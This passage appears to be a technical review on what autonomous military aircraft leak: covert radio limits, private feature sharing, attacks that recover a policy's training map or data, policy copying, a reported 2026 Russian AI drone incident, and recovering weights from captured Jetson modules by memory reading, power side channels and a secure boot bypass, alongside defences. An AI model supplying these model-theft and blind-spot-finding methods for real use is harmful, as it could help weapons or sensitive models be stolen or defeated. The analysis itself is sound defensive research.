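The law depends on the watcher knowing what the channel looks like when nothing is sent. For channels with a finite set of symbols, *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states that the law applies if no mixture of the other symbols produces the same output at the watcher as sending nothing. If some mixture does, the sender can imitate silence while transmitting, and the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to n. This is impossible with ordinary radio noise, because any signal adds energy.

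A real watcher may be less certain about the noise. If it knows the noise level only to within 5 per cent, any total between 950,000 and 1,050,000 units over a million uses looks normal, so an extra 141 units, or even several thousand, will not stand out. The allowable power no longer has to shrink as the transmission gets longer, so the square-root limit disappears. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites work on this exception, on jammers that vary the noise without knowing when the sender transmits, and on watchers who do not know the time of transmission. Uncertainty about timing helps the sender less than uncertainty about noise, because the watcher can test every possible time and needs only a somewhat higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

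The watcher can often remove these exceptions by measuring the noise for longer, comparing two receivers or locating the jammer. The sender cannot check whether the watcher has done so.

A sender can also hide data in the timing of packets. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* describes a result for queues, whose delays are random anyway, in which the rate of hidden data does not fall to zero if the sender and receiver share a large enough key. Similarly, an aircraft that pads its transmissions into a constant encrypted stream can replace dummy packets with real ones at any rate the stream allows, and an observer can't tell the difference. This hides whether the aircraft has anything to report, although anyone within range can tell that it is transmitting.

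These theorems are not specific to aircraft, and flight makes some of their conditions harder to meet. From 1,000 metres up, an aircraft has a line of sight to receivers more than 100 kilometres away over flat ground, so it may have many watchers. It must set its transmission power low enough to hide from the nearest one, whose position it may not know. In the earlier example, a watcher at half the assumed distance would receive four times the power, and the watcher's total error would fall from 0.96 to 0.84. A watcher with radar can already see the aircraft and may combine the radio evidence with the aircraft's movements. Covert transmission would still help to hide the times at which the aircraft reports.

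### Sharing features instead of images

An aircraft too small to run a whole neural network can run the first part and send the intermediate results, called features, to a server or another aircraft that runs the rest. Features take up less space than the original image, but an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct sensitive details from them.

Seif, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels*, which they revised in January 2026, propose a way to limit this. It works as follows:

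1. The device computes d features and scales them down if their overall size exceeds a limit, C.
2. It compresses them to r numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix.
3. It adds Gaussian noise and transmits the numbers directly as signal strengths.
4. The server rescales what it receives, approximately reverses the compression and completes the classification.

The noise is meant to provide a form of differential privacy. Any two sets of features within the size limit count as neighbours, as in the local form described earlier, with a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Seif and colleagues also give a lower bound on the eavesdropper's squared error. If the signal reaches the eavesdropper at its original strength, the bound is

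error ≥ r × N × D² / (D² + r × N),

where N is the noise in each number the eavesdropper receives and D is the greatest possible size of the compressed vector. With r = 10 and D² = 100, the bound is 9.1 for N = 1 and 50 for N = 10. It approaches 100 as the noise grows, since an eavesdropper who knows only the size limit can always guess zero.

The formula describes only the worst case for an eavesdropper who merely rescales the signal, although the paper presents it as a general guarantee. D is a cautious upper limit that real vectors may never approach. In one of Seif and colleagues' plots, C is 2, the device starts with 50 features, and the matrix entries have a scale of 0.01. For ten transmitted numbers, the formula gives an eavesdropper error of at least 2.4 at any privacy level. But the values in the compressed vector are so small that an eavesdropper who ignored the signal and guessed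 zero for every number would have an average squared error of about 0.008.

An eavesdropper may also know what such images usually look like, for example from aerial photographs of the same region. Seif and colleagues say that the bound covers deep networks too, but they accept that extra data can improve a reconstruction.

Squared error is a questionable measure of leakage here. It adds up the errors in all the transmitted numbers, so it can rise when the device sends more, even though the eavesdropper then learns more. A device that sent nothing would score zero, which would count as the most leakage possible. Mutual information would not have this problem.

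The differential privacy guarantee is sounder because it doesn't depend on what the eavesdropper knows, but the published noise level is too low. The proof replaces (√r + √d)² with r + d, but the inequality it uses gives 2(r + d). Doubling the noise variance corrects the error.

Noise also affects the server. Seif and colleagues show that the server classifies correctly with a probability of at least

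P₀ × (1 − server's squared error / Δ²),

where P₀ is its accuracy without noise and Δ is how far the features can move before the classification changes. If P₀ is 0.9 and the squared error is a fifth of Δ², accuracy is at least 72 per cent. They state that a suitable decoder can eliminate the error from compression, but ten numbers cannot determine fifty. The server has to rely on patterns in the features, and an eavesdropper can learn the same patterns.

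In their simulation, which classified three-dimensional shapes, sending more numbers reduced accuracy under strong privacy because noise had to be added to each one. Sending more helped only once ε reached about 10. At that level, a transmission can be about 22,000 times as likely under one set of features as under another, so the privacy guarantee is very weak. The plots of accuracy use a size limit of 100 and those of the eavesdropper's error use 2, so they do not show that one setting gives both high accuracy and high eavesdropper error. *Collaborative Inference over Wireless Channels with Feature Differential Privacy* (2024) describes an earlier method with a similar trade-off. Taking account of the quality of the features makes its transmission schemes classify more accurately but leak more.

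The method works best if the server has a better channel than the eavesdropper, since both receive the noise that the device adds. Seif and colleagues therefore consider a transmitter with very many antennas, which focuses the signal on the server. The information that the eavesdropper gets approaches zero as the number of antennas grows, but a small aircraft has room for only a few.

If a platform has an encrypted digital link, encryption already hides the features from this eavesdropper. Noise would matter more against a legitimate recipient, such as a partner aircraft that an opponent has captured along with its keys. That aircraft would have the good channel, so only the noise and compression applied by the sender beforehand would protect the features. Both also make the features less useful to partners that haven't been captured.

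## What a trained policy's behaviour reveals about its training

An aircraft's manoeuvres can also reveal how its developers trained its software. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a training environment and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Others come from imitating recorded demonstrations. In both cases the policy adapts to particular maps, recordings and rewards, and its behaviour can retain traces of them. The reward is a utility function, so an observer can try to estimate it much as it would estimate a radar's. An opponent may also want to copy the whole policy, identify its training environment, test whether a particular recording was in its training data, or find situations that it handles badly.

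### Recovering the training environment

In an early demonstration, *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained software to cross a small grid map using an overhead picture of it, then removed the obstacles. The software still followed its old route, although the picture now showed a clear path. Anyone who knew its action in every cell could therefore work out roughly where the obstacles had been.

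Their main experiment used 20 random floor plans of 7 by 7 cells. The policy received distance readings in eight directions and could move one cell or stay put. The attacker could not see the policy's parameters but could query its actions. It also knew the reward and some design rules, such as that walls are one cell thick. It searched for the map as follows:

1. It generates many random maps that obey the rules.
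2. It trains a policy for each map and counts the positions where that policy's action matches the target's.
3. It keeps the best maps, then adds new ones by combining pairs of good maps and flipping a few cells at random.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it picks the map with the most matches.

The table gives the share of cells that this genetic search and two simpler searches recovered correctly.

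| What the target policy reveals | Random search | Search by reinforcement learning | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its chosen action | 61.31% | 81.63% | 89.55% |
| The probability of every action | 68.55% | 71.42% | 95.83% |

The best result amounts to about 47 of the 49 cells, after a little over an hour of computing.

Pan and colleagues also considered an attacker with a list of candidate environments. The attacker trains several "shadow" policies in each candidate, runs them in all the others, and trains a classifier to infer the training environment from the pattern of rewards. The attacker then runs the target policy in every candidate and gives the rewards to the classifier. In a car-racing simulator with five levels of road friction, the classifier picked the right level 94.3 per cent of the time. For three simulated walking robots, with six or nine variants each, it was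 right 81.3 to 88.9 per cent of the time. The attacker needs the whole pattern because the highest reward doesn't always identify the training environment. A policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough ones.

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used a similar genetic search on a 5 by 5 grid and recovered only half of it, which is no better than random guessing if each cell is either open or blocked. They were testing a method for removing training data, not trying to build the strongest attack, but their result suggests that Pan and colleagues' recovery rates depend heavily on the set-up. Ye and colleagues' policies had trained in about twenty grids instead of one, which may explain the difference.

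*General agents contain world models* (2025), by contrast, proves that the policy of an agent able to achieve many complex goals must encode a model of how its environment responds to actions, and that this model becomes more accurate as the agent improves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information in unpredictable surroundings. However, extracting the model requires both the policy and its goals, and someone watching an aircraft has neither.

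### Testing whether particular data were used

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If an opponent has a recording of a flight over a site, a positive result would suggest that the aircraft's developers had prepared for that site.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on simulated robots that hop, run or walk. The attacker trains similar policies on its own data and uses them to teach a classifier which training and output sequences belong together. The attacker then uses the classifier to compare a suspected training sequence with the target's actions. The classifier was more than 84 per cent accurate for single trajectories and more than 97 per cent accurate for groups. Longer trajectories leaked more. Accuracy fell considerably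 when the attacker shuffled the actions in its own training data, so much of the evidence lies in their order. But the researchers labelled each pair by whether both sequences belonged to the same trained model, so the classifier may have recognised a whole batch of data rather than the individual trajectory.

More recent work covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such models on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks, then tried to identify which demonstrations had been used. The table gives their average scores for two models. Each score is the probability that the test ranks a random training example above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5.

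| Evidence | Unit tested | OpenVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the recorded action | One moment | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Small changes between successive actions | Whole demonstration | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Steady rate of change | Whole demonstration | 0.999 | 0.72 |

Smooth movement therefore identified OpenVLA's training demonstrations almost perfectly but was weak evidence for π0-fast. Peng and colleagues also report detection rates for whole demonstrations at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but they tested only 100 demonstrations that were not used in training, so the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate they could measure was 1 per cent.

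For single moments, the comparison with the recorded action identified about 70 per cent of OpenVLA's training examples at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one candidate in a hundred is training data, only about 41 per cent of positive results are correct.

Peng and colleagues call these attacks "black-box" because they use only the model's actions, but the attacker still chooses the input by replaying the recorded images with the original instruction. Someone watching an aircraft would have to wait for it to meet the same scene on the same task. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds traces of training in language models, but its test requires the model's internals and a copy from before the reinforcement learning stage. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists another membership attack on robot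 models, VLALeaks, supported only by offline tests.

### Copying a policy and finding its weak points

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) treats copying a policy as imitation learning, in which one policy learns to reproduce another's actions. The attacker runs the target policy in its normal environment and sees its situation and actions, but knows nothing about its design.

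The attacker first identifies the training algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. On Cart-Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the classifier chose correctly among five algorithms 82.4 per cent of the time. This figure is probably too high, because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, so sequences from the same policy could appear in both the training and test data. For new policies trained with different settings, average accuracy was 71.6 to 80 per cent, still far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

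The attacker then trains a copy with the target's algorithm, along with a second network that learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's. The best copies earned the same reward as the target. For one algorithm, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the target's in 97 per cent of states. Copies trained with a different algorithm rarely earned as much. Copying also removed a watermark, a hidden behaviour that an owner adds to prove ownership.

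An opponent who has a copy of the policy can find small changes to the sensor input that mislead the copy, then try them on the original. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) had already explored this idea. Chen and colleagues found that, in the video game Pong, these changes worked more often if both policies were trained with the same algorithm.

The attacker in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) needs less access. It overhears only the target's actions and rewards, and trains substitutes on related tasks. But an aircraft in flight usually has no reward signal to overhear, because developers compute rewards during training. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies misleading patches placed in a robot's view, and even its attacker without internal access can submit images and read the planned actions. *One Patch, Many Policies*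 (2026) notes that attacks can also transfer between models. An attacker who relies on transfer doesn't need the target's internals, but still needs a suitable substitute.

### From a software interface to a flight

An observer of a flight sees only how the aircraft moves in whatever situations arise, whereas someone with access to the software can choose an input, repeat it thousands of times and read the exact output. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, call this difference the "Physical Observation Gap". The observer does not know exactly when the policy makes each decision, the vehicle's physics distort the policy's commands, and the vehicle's main movements mask small variations.

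Estimating the probability of one action in one situation with a typical error of 0.02 takes about 625 independent observations if the true probability is near one half. A program could query the policy 625 times in moments, but an aircraft may meet that situation only once per flight. A policy that acts 20 times a second makes 12,000 decisions in ten minutes, but successive decisions respond to almost the same situation. On Pan and colleagues' map, even a trip between opposite corners by the shortest route would visit only 13 of the 49 cells.

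| Aim | Access in the published tests | What an observer of a flight could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the training map | Free queries, the reward, the rules for valid maps | Look for unexplained detours over many flights |
| Pick the environment from a list | Runs in every candidate environment | Compare performance in the conditions that happen to occur |
| Test for particular data | Exact commands, and often replayed recordings | Compare flight paths with a recording of a similar task |
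| Copy the policy | Runs at will, with states and actions visible | Imitate visible manoeuvres without knowing the sensor inputs |
| Find weak points | A good copy, or inputs of the attacker's choice | Note mistakes, or provoke them with decoys |

Gomrokchi and colleagues' attack may come closest to working on a flight, because it uses the order of actions and doesn't require the attacker to choose the policy's inputs. But it uses exact commands, and the attacker needs similar training software.

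Amir and colleagues showed that an observer can recover some information about a policy from a robot's movement. They hid a faint pattern in the random part of a wheeled robot's commands and reliably detected it with motion-capture cameras, using 50 seconds of movement (about 1,000 decisions) at a time. Ordinary video also worked in simulation. But they had designed the pattern to survive and the detector had the secret key, whereas an opponent looking for accidental traces of training has neither advantage.

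None of these studies tested a real aircraft. The closest tests used the wheeled robot and a simulated landing task in Ye and colleagues' work, so it is unknown how much an observer could learn about training from a real flight. An opponent who captured a working aircraft could query its policy directly, which would make the published attacks much more relevant.

### Training that leaves fewer traces

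Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the policy. Typically, the software caps each record's effect on an update and adds random noise. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies for simulated control tasks performed worse and less consistently as privacy tightened. On a pendulum task, though, performance fell only once ε, which is smaller when privacy is stricter, reached the range of 1 to 10. The noise, the caps and the switch to training on whole trajectories all reduced performance. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) finds that developers can limit the drop in performance by balancing the noise against how much the policy may change in each update.

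In theory, differential privacy slows learning proportionally less as the amount of data grows. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) shows that privacy often adds only a lower-order term to the amount of data needed. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) bounds the total reward lost while learning over K episodes. The main term grows as K^(3/4) with or without privacy, and the larger of the terms privacy adds grows as K^(5/8). Ignoring constants, that added term is 32 per cent of the main one after 10,000 episodes and 10 per cent after 100 million.

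Private training on a small data set can leave a policy worse than it was before. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) tested policies that learn from preferences, using synthetic data and an ε of 1. One existing private method produced a policy worse than the starting one in all 30 runs with 100 examples, and in 47 per cent of runs with 1,000.

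Differential privacy also protects single records better than facts that many records share. If ε is 1 for one trajectory, it rises to 100 for a set of 100 trajectories, which gives no protection in practice. A site that appears in every training flight can therefore still leak. Private training does not stop anyone from copying the finished policy either.

Training in varied environments may protect the map better. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy that can navigate anywhere would reveal little about one floor plan, but they did not test this. Ye and colleagues provide indirect support. When they retrained a policy without one of its environments, it performed almost as well in that environment as before, so good performance in a place did not show that the policy had trained there. Neither study measured the downsides of the extra variety.

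Randomising actions has a more measurable effect. On one set of tasks, Peng and colleagues' undefended OpenVLA model succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and had a leakage score of about 0.92. Choosing at random among likely actions reduced the score to 0.85 with no loss of success. Randomly switching off parts of the network reduced it to 0.72, with 67.2 per cent success. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them also reduced leakage, but success fell sharply. An attacker who can repeat a query may average out some of this randomness. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the random policy leaked more than the fixed one because the attacker could read its probabilities.

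Developers can also limit how often training repeats the same data, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the leak appears early. After 1,000 training steps, the leakage score had risen from 0.50 to 0.80, while the success rate was 60 per cent. Stopping there would lower the success rate by about ten percentage points and leave most of the leak. By that point, training had drawn 128,000 examples from only 216 demonstrations, so a larger data set might help more than stopping early.

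*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes that developers slightly alter the images in the demonstrations they publish, so that policies trained on them fail in normal surroundings. This does not protect against an opponent who films the aircraft.

Developers can also try to remove an environment's influence on a policy after training. Ye and colleagues do this by making the policy perform badly in that environment. In their grid world, the average journey in the removed environment grew from 19 steps to 56, with little change elsewhere. In the simulated landing task, collisions tripled. They argue that randomness in the altered policy hides the original layout, but if the policy fails in only one environment, an opponent may still be able to tell which one its developers wanted to hide.

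## Recovering models from captured aircraft

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators had read some of the drones' software and data from an onboard computer. According to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, with cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group transmitted. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small robotics computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course. The experts said the code also showed which kinds of targets the drone could recognise.

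Propane tanks were one of those kinds, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua says the code contains target templates.

Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, but the description of its contents comes only from the Ukrainian side. It is also unclear which aircraft the readable module came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck the city, while The Insider mentions it after describing the wreckage of other drones. Neither account mentions anyone recovering the model's weights or running the model.

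The drones transmitted no radio signals for interceptors to pick up. But a drone that flies without an operator has to carry its maps and target recognition on board. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

### What the storage can hold

| Stored item | What it reveals | What else a captor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the aircraft can recognise, and how reliably | Run a copy and look for its blind spots |
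| Class labels | Which objects the aircraft looks for | Predict which objects it will ignore |
| Maps and terrain images | The route, and probably the target area | Watch or defend the same route |
| Logs | Where the aircraft flew and what it detected | Compare its detections with what was really there |
| Keys | Little by themselves | Decrypt recorded messages, or pose as the aircraft |

Maps can reveal the goal more quickly than any of the methods for inferring it from the flight path. Suppose the captor thought the aircraft could have been heading anywhere within 3,200 square kilometres, and the stored images cover a strip of 50 square kilometres. If the goal must lie in that strip, the images have leaked 6 bits of information about its location.

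The captor can read directly from the logs what an inverse filter has to reconstruct. If the aircraft recorded each detection, a captor that knows where its own vehicles were that day can count the sensor's misses and false alarms.

The weights are probably the most valuable item, since a whole fleet may share them. A captor with a working copy of the model can show it thousands of photographs of the captor's own vehicles under different covers. If the model recognises an uncovered lorry in 95 photographs out of 100 but one under netting in only 20, the captor has found a blind spot. The captor can also use the copy to design misleading images, as with a policy copied from an aircraft's behaviour. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that these images are likely to fool even models with a different design.

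Developers can replace the class labels with numbers, but this offers little protection if the captor can run the model. The captor can recover a label by showing the model a picture of, for example, a propane tank and noting which output responds.

### Reading the weights from a running computer

Encrypted storage protects a model only until the computer loads it. The processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and many small computers keep them in ordinary memory shared with the rest of the system. Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, loaded three networks onto a Jetson AGX Xavier and recovered every byte of their weights from that memory. The method required administrator rights but did not rely on a software flaw. A captor would first have to obtain those rights, which is the purpose of attacks on the start-up process.

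Even without access to the software, a captor may be able to measure what the processor gives off. Each time a bit in a chip changes between 0 and 1, a little electric charge moves. The chip's power consumption and the electromagnetic field around it therefore vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. A neural network repeatedly multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

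new total = old total + weight × input.

A captor who knows the input and the old total can calculate the new total that each possible weight would give, and how strong a signal that total would produce. The right weight is the one whose predicted signals best match the measurements over many inputs.

Suppose the old total is zero, the weight is either 3 or 5, and the inputs are 1, 3 and 5. With a weight of 3, the new totals are 3, 9 and 15, which in binary contain two, two and four ones. With a weight of 5, they are 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three ones. If the signal is weak for the first two inputs and strong for the last, the weight is 3. A real 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, and thousands of other operations add noise, so the captor needs far more measurements.

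Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *BarraCUDA* to recover weights from the graphics processors of two Jetson computers. They describe their work as the first to recover a network's parameters from a graphics processor by physical measurement.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
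| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Runs of the network needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Extracting a million weights one at a time, at five minutes each, would take 9.5 years, but the calculations can run in parallel, so 100 computers would need about five weeks. The network in these tests has millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting all of them was beyond their own computing resources, but not those of a well-funded company or state.

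Besides computing time, the attacker faces another obstacle in the deeper layers of the 8-bit network. Each step there adds four products at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. This raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion, unless the attacker can find or create inputs that make three of the four products zero.

The attacker also needs physical access to a computer that still runs the model, an identical computer to practise on, and knowledge of the network's architecture (its layers and how they connect). The attacker must know the inputs and, for the 8-bit network, choose them. A second Jetson Orin is easy to get. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that resale markets supply the module even where Nvidia does not sell it. A crash that destroys the processor would prevent the attack but might leave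 the storage readable.

Not knowing a model's architecture is probably not much of a barrier to recovering it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on several kinds of processor that recover architectures, weights or inputs. In one, a program on the same processor as a standard image classifier monitored how the classifier used the cache, a small, fast memory, and reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16. If all 5.4 trillion were equally likely beforehand, the cache leaked about 38 bits. Another attack recovered a network's structure from its pattern of memory accesses, even though the data in memory were encrypted.

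### From single weights to a working copy

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, shows that stealing a whole model is much harder than the times per weight in *BarraCUDA* suggest. Those times make it seem that an attacker would only need to buy enough computers.

The earlier experiment used random weights and inputs. When the researchers estimated each weight, they used the true values of the preceding weights instead of their own estimates, so mistakes could not build up. Qaiss and colleagues reproduced these conditions in simulation and adjusted the noise until their results matched the original results. They then simulated the attack on a trained version of the same kind of network, using realistic images and letting mistakes carry over from one estimate to the next.

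| Simulated conditions | First-layer weights recovered exactly | Second-layer weights recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and inputs, earlier values known | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, realistic images, earlier values estimated | 33.9% | 1.74% |

With 288 weights in the second layer, 1.74 per cent is just five. Both simulations used 12.24 million runs of the network.

One reason is that a trained network discards detail. An image classifier turns many different pictures into a few categories, so the values in its deeper layers vary less, and many are always zero. The attacker needs variety to tell one possible weight from another. Rounding also hides weights. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format can represent only numbers about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.003 both leave the total at 8, so the attacker cannot use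 that step to tell them apart.

The attack needs more runs for deeper layers and deeper networks. Even without noise, approximating the second layer of an 11-layer network took 500 runs, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Approximating the whole network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 runs were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000.

Noise multiplies the number of runs needed to recover a network. A small eight-layer network needed 5,000 runs without noise and about 400,000 with simulated noise of 8 units. Qaiss and colleagues estimate the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements at 850 units on the same scale.

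A captor rarely needs an exact copy. For the 11-layer network, the approximate copy was as accurate as the original, although many of the copy's weights were wrong. A partial copy can also help. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took fewer labelled pictures than training a whole network. Misleading images designed on the copy also fooled the original more often when they had recovered more layers correctly.

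These results may underestimate a future attacker, because the noise estimate depends on measurements published in 2023. *Kraken* (2026) describes a more accurate model of how graphics processors consume energy and a more efficient attack at close range. It also gives the first evidence that signals from a desktop graphics processor running a language model are detectable farther away, but detecting these signals falls far short of recovering the model from them. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a way to recover a 32-bit weight exactly, but only one weight.

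Qaiss and colleagues also did not test integer networks, which avoid the floating-point rounding problem. Many small computers use 8-bit weights to save power, and *BarraCUDA* needed far fewer measurements for those than for 16-bit weights. The difficulty of stealing a floating-point model is therefore only weak evidence that an 8-bit model is safe from theft.

None of these experiments used a captured aircraft. A captor who could read the weights from storage would have little reason to spend ten days measuring emissions. A captor could also often learn enough by running the model and copying its behaviour.

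### Matching defences to threats

Oesch and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a system is secure should state how many measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices they assume the attacker has. By that standard, most defences for a captured aircraft protect against only one or two routes of attack.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Reading the storage by itself | A computer that unlocks its own storage |
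| Secure boot | Starting the computer with the captor's software | Flaws in the approved software |
| Keys only in volatile memory | Unlocking the aircraft after a loss of power | Capture with the power on |
| Erasure on capture | Reading whatever it has erased | A crash that disables it |
| Decryption inside the chip | Reading the weights from shared memory | Measuring emissions, running the model |
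| Masked computation | Working out weights from emissions | Copying the model's behaviour |
| Carrying less | Losing what is not on board | Losing what the mission needs |

Encrypted storage would have stopped the simple reading that investigators reported in Zaporizhzhia. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* describes how to encrypt storage on the Jetson Orin family, but the developer has to enable encryption. An older version of *Disk Encryption* notes that start-up files remain unencrypted because the computer has to read them before it can unlock anything else.

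An aircraft that can start without a person present must carry everything needed to unlock its files, so anyone who captures it has that too. Secure boot is meant to stop a captor from substituting a program that copies the unlocked files, by checking a digital signature on each piece of software before the computer runs it.

This protection has already failed on Jetson computers. *Security advisory secure boot bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux*, from the security company ONEKEY, reports that researchers with physical access used a flaw in an approved start-up script to take control of the computer and recover the key to its storage. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, and ONEKEY considers Nvidia's overall design sound. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154*, in the US government's vulnerability database, appears to describe the same flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) rates it 7.6 out of 10 for severity and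 classes the attack as low-complexity.

An update protects only the aircraft that receive it, so a captor can keep a wreck until somebody discovers a flaw in its software. Widely used hardware adds to the risk because one flaw can expose several weapons. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence has also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile.

### Keys that disappear

Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off. If the ground crew loads the key into volatile memory before take-off and the aircraft never stores it permanently, a loss of power makes the encrypted storage unreadable. The captor also can't restart the model to query it or measure its emissions. However, a brief power failure in flight would leave the aircraft without its model or maps. Sending the key again by radio would break radio silence and give an interceptor something to record.

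Active erasure requires the aircraft to detect its capture and then destroy its secrets. Overwriting 64 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes about two minutes, while erasing a key takes almost no time and makes anything encrypted with it unreadable. But a crash may cut the power or break the sensor before the erasure starts. Explosives can fail in the same way, as the intact drones in Zaporizhzhia show.

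Volatile memory loses the key when a crash cuts the power, and active erasure can remove it when the power stays on. Suppose 80 per cent of crashes cut the power at once, and active erasure works in 90 per cent of the others. An aircraft that stored its key permanently and relied on active erasure would leave the key behind in 82 per cent of crashes. If it held the key only in volatile memory and also used active erasure, the figure would be 2 per cent. Volatile memory can still keep its contents briefly after the power goes off, and Naskar lists reading it during that time as a known physical attack.

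Erasure can also happen at the wrong moment. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can deliberately trigger a tamper alarm may be able to shut a device down when it is most needed. An aircraft that erased its model whenever it sensed a violent jolt might disable itself in turbulence.

### Protecting the model while it runs

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the system cannot read. On small devices it usually has little memory, so many designs run only part of the model there. According to Oesch and colleagues, an attacker can get around this split by using the public model that the developers started from. They also cite attacks that broke two trusted execution environments by using the processor's power controls to cause errors.

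Naskar proposes keeping all the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them inside the chip, a small piece at a time, just before use. The processor can prepare the decryption while it waits for the data, so the projected loss of memory bandwidth is only 1.6 per cent. Encrypting memory in large blocks can require up to 32 times as much data traffic when the model needs only a small piece. The chip could clear its decrypted data in about 5 to 10 microseconds. Nobody has built this design in silicon, and the main projection is for a laptop processor. The proposal also excludes attacks that measure emissions.

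Masking limits what emissions reveal by splitting each sensitive number into random parts. A weight of 5 might be 12 − 7 in one run and 8 − 3 in the next. The circuit works on the parts separately, so measuring either part alone reveals nothing about the weight. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking increased the product of chip area and computing time by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. If the chip stayed the same size, a model that could process 30 pictures a second without masking would process about six with it.

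Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the shuffled order from the same kinds of measurements. Mohammadi and colleagues also list added noise and metal shielding. Noise uses more power, and shielding adds cost and would add weight. A captor with a workshop can remove a shield, so shielding protects better against a distant receiver than against someone who has the aircraft.

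Another approach is to change the weights without changing what the model does. For a common type of neuron, doubling everything that goes in and halving the weights that carry its output forward doesn't change the final result. Neither does reordering the neurons, if the next layer follows the new order. Oesch and colleagues suggest choosing a new arrangement at every start or even every run, so that the captor cannot simply average its measurements. But the scrambled weights are still a working model, so a captor who recovers all of one arrangement can use it without unscrambling it.

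### Carrying less, or sharing less

Developers can reduce what a captor could recover from an aircraft by leaving out unused object classes, limiting the maps to the planned route and not keeping logs from earlier flights. Each omission makes the aircraft less flexible. An aircraft with maps of only a narrow corridor, for instance, might not be able to find its way after a detour around bad weather.

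Carrying less map data may also be the wrong choice, because a map of only one approach reveals the target. If the aircraft stores equally detailed maps of the approaches to ten plausible sites, a captor who considers the sites equally likely still has 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which is the target. Storage is light, so extra maps burden the aircraft much less than the detours needed to hide a destination in flight. The maps hide the target only if nothing else on board, such as a stored route, points to it.

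Operators can also make one capture less damaging to the rest of the fleet. Oesch and colleagues propose giving each aircraft a different model, so that a weakness in one does not necessarily affect the others. Developers would then have to train, test and update many models. Images made to mislead one model often mislead independently trained models too, and the benefit probably shrinks as the opponent captures more aircraft. Researchers have trained groups of models to have different weaknesses, but usually for use together on one device. It is still unclear how well this protects a fleet in which each aircraft carries only one of them.

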